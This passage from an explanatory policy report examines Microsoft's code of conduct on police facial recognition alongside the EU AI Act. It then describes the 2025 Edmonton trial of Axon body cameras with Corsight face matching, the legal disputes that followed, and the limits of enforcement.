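Live facial recognition through fixed cameras abroad, which press accounts seemed to leave open, is therefore almost completely banned. This is a real restriction for some police forces. In the United Kingdom, live facial recognition led to 1,300 arrests in the two years before December 2025, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

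Police abroad may not use body cameras to search for suspects in real time, but the mobile-camera clause does not apply to a search of the recording the next morning, so Microsoft could approve one. The clause's scope therefore depends heavily on what "real-time" means.

### "Real-time" and "uncontrolled"

Microsoft doesn't define "real-time". A camera captures a face, software compares it with a list, and a person learns the result, but the code of conduct doesn't specify which of these steps has to be immediate. For example, software might compare every face within a second but show the officer nothing until the end of the shift.

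This probably still counts as real-time, because the mobile-camera clause uses "real-time" to describe the technology rather than the alert. But Microsoft's reason for refusing the California request gives some support to the other reading. Microsoft refused because officers would have held innocent people for questioning, and officers can't hold someone over a match that none of them has seen.

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, defines "real-time" more precisely. Under Recital 17, a system is real-time if the capture, comparison and identification all happen "without a significant delay", and police can't avoid the rules by building in a minor delay. The Act treats searches of older recordings as "post" identification, which has lighter rules. It doesn't specify how many minutes count as a significant delay, so a case like the end-of-shift results could still be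 disputed.

The two texts also describe places differently. Microsoft's "uncontrolled" seems to refer to image quality, since its written account of the California refusal mentions the difficulty of recognising faces in such settings. The EU definition depends on who can enter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a space is publicly accessible if an undetermined number of people can go in, even if they have to meet conditions first. A well-lit stadium gate where everyone faces the camera might therefore be publicly accessible under EU law but still count as controlled in Microsoft's sense.

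A roadside stop is hard to classify under Microsoft's wording. An officer can tell a driver to look straight at the body camera, which controls the pose but not the light. The stop probably still counts as uncontrolled, because Microsoft gives officers on patrol as an example of an uncontrolled setting.

### What European police may do

EU law prohibits police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, whether the camera is fixed or mobile. A member state may pass a law that allows it for three purposes:

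- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. The force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, and two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

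Microsoft's code of conduct is stricter than EU law in one respect. An EU country could let its police search live footage from station cameras for an abducted child, with a judge's approval. Microsoft's code has no exception for that search, so the police would need another supplier.

A different rule covers targeted searches of old footage. Police must get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, with some exceptions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. *Article 26.10*, on the compliance site myctrl.tools, includes an exemption for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on objective facts linked to the offence. Detectives trying to make an initial identification of the station robber could probably rely on that exemption and search without authorisation.

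These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them for stand-alone biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation also added prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. The postponement applies to the chapter on high-risk systems, so the ban on live identification remains in force.

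While the EU was still negotiating the Act, the digital rights group CDT Europe objected to its distinction between live and later searches. Its briefing, covered in Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*, called the distinction "arbitrary" because police could stockpile faces from untargeted scanning. Body cameras make this objection more serious, since they fill an archive with the faces of everyone an officer meets. The objection applies less strongly to Microsoft's code, which also forbids later searches unless Microsoft approves them. But Microsoft, unlike a European judge, doesn't have to give reasons tied to a particular case.

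### Other companies' software on Microsoft's servers

All of these restrictions apply only when a police force uses Microsoft's AI. The code covers "Microsoft AI Services", but Azure also rents out ordinary servers and storage, where customers can install their own software. If a force ran another company's face matcher on a rented Azure server, the police clauses would most likely not apply. The ban in the Azure licensing terms would not apply either, because it covers only Microsoft's own facial recognition services. Microsoft's general terms would still forbid breaking the law.

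Whether the ban applies now depends on how the customer gets the software. Since July 2026, Microsoft's code of conduct has covered other companies' models in the Foundry catalogue. The same model run on a server the customer manages would probably fall outside the code.

Police can easily find alternatives to Azure OpenAI. In *Facial Recognition*, the Edmonton Police Service in Canada reports that it already uses software from NEC, a Japanese technology company, in criminal investigations, and that hundreds of agencies worldwide use the same software.

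One product can also combine technology from several suppliers. Microsoft forbids customers to use its services for facial recognition, but it doesn't forbid them to buy it elsewhere. Axon could therefore use GPT-4 on Azure to draft reports and another company's algorithm to match faces from the same body camera. In December 2025, Axon began testing face matching with an outside algorithm in Edmonton, Alberta.

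### Axon's return to facial recognition

Axon had avoided the technology for six years. In 2019 the Axon AI Ethics Board, a group of outside advisers, concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon paused its plans. Eight board members, including former chair Barry Friedman, resigned in 2022 over a proposed drone armed with a Taser.

In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Axon's chief executive, Smith (2025), argued that the technology had since become much more accurate. He called the Edmonton trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He also wrote that Axon would use what it learned abroad in later evaluations, including those in the United States. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish the evidence of improvement, and that a pilot needed more transparency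 and accountability than this one had.

Motorola Solutions, Axon's main American competitor, has been more cautious. It said it could add facial recognition to its body cameras but had chosen not to use it for "proactive identification". It did not rule out doing so in the future.

### How the Edmonton trial worked

The trial began on 3 December with up to 50 officers. As Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) explains, the software ran automatically whenever a camera was actively recording. It worked in "Silent Mode", so officers on duty got no alerts. Specially trained officers checked the possible matches later.

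The watch list contained 7,065 people. Police had flagged 6,341 of them, for example as violent, armed or likely to escape, and the other 724 had warrants for serious crimes. Police tested only in daylight, and Acting Superintendent Kurt Martin said light and cold would both affect whether they judged the test a success.

The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reported that the system compared the faces of everyone within 13 feet of the camera. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) gave the range as roughly four feet, probably a mix-up of units, since 13 feet is about four metres. Police said they would delete images that matched nobody on the list.

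Smith wrote that Axon sets the software to avoid naming the wrong person, even if it then misses some people on the list. This matters because the list is long. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, checking innocent passers-by against 7,065 faces would wrongly match about seven in every thousand. The real error rate could be higher or lower, and it probably differs between groups. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

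After the trial, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* described the system as "operator-initiated" because it searched only when an officer had started recording. That label makes the search sound more selective than it was, since the software compared every face in range once recording began.

### Would Microsoft's code have prohibited it?

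If Axon had used Microsoft's face matching, the trial would have broken the general ban unless Microsoft had approved it. It would probably also have broken the mobile-camera clause, because police were using mobile cameras to look for people on a watch list in streets where they could not control the light or weather. The only doubt is whether matching faces during recording counts as "real-time" when nobody sees the result until later. Being a pilot would not have exempted the trial, because Microsoft's testing exceptions cover the safety and security of AI systems, not trials of police tools.

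But Axon used an algorithm from Corsight AI, so the code most likely did not apply. Public accounts of the trial do not establish where the matching ran. Malwarebytes wrote that the cameras sent images to "a cloud service" without naming the provider. Microsoft's *Security and reliability are the cornerstones for Axon Evidence, built on Azure* (2024) describes how Axon's evidence storage runs on Azure, which gives some reason to suspect that the matching did too. But that article is about storing and managing evidence, and it appeared almost two years before the trial. Even if the matching ran on Azure, the police clauses would apply only if a Microsoft AI service had helped to recognise the faces.

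### What followed in 2026

Axon declined to name its supplier when the trial began. CBC News identified the supplier as Corsight on 13 April 2026 in *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026). It also cited reports that Corsight's technology had been used for mass surveillance in Gaza. Biometric Update reported that Essex Police in England had temporarily paused their use of Corsight's model after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias.

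A "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week during the trial, and police asked to extend it by three weeks, into January. It is unclear whether they got the extension.

Police and Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, also continued to dispute whether the law required her approval for the trial. She received their privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. Police argued that they had to submit the assessment but did not need it approved for a test. McLeod disagreed, saying that "there is no exception in the act for pilots", according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

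Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called it probably the highest-risk algorithmic surveillance programme she had observed in Canada. Ben Henderson, chair of Edmonton's police commission, disputed her view of the law. The commission had reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection, because the project would only collect data for a later assessment.

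Police do not appear to have published any results. In February, Global News' *‘Need to do things differently’* (2026) reported that the commission and a committee of police chiefs would review the findings before deciding on further tests. In April, Henderson still expected a report before any further action. Until that report appears, the trial offers no public evidence that the software identifies people correctly. The trial's design could not show whether live alerts make officers safer.

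In October 2026, Axon announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models (Axon, 2026). This could let it do more without a cloud service. The announcement does not mention facial recognition, but if a future camera compared faces with a watch list stored on the device, no cloud provider's code of conduct would prevent it.

The Pro version also has a lens that scans driver's licences, which gives an officer a name without face matching and lets them search for warrants in seconds. The US police clause would not stop a Microsoft model from reading the licence, although the tracking ban might if the driver had not consented.

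### Enforcement

Microsoft has sole discretion over enforcement, so the code also does not commit it to investigate every report, cut off every customer that breaks a rule or publish its decisions. The public might therefore not know whether Microsoft enforces the police clauses. European police, by contrast, must notify two regulators each time they use live identification under one of the legal exceptions.

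Outsiders would also struggle to report a breach. Microsoft asks people reporting misuse for evidence of it and any technical details its service returned. Someone stopped by police after a false match is unlikely to have either, and may not know that software was involved. That leaves most detection to Microsoft's abuse monitoring, and some customers are exempt from it.

In Edmonton, more than four months passed between the start of the trial and the news that Corsight had supplied the algorithm. If Microsoft had been the supplier, the people whose faces the cameras scanned could not have known during that time that there was a code of conduct to invoke.
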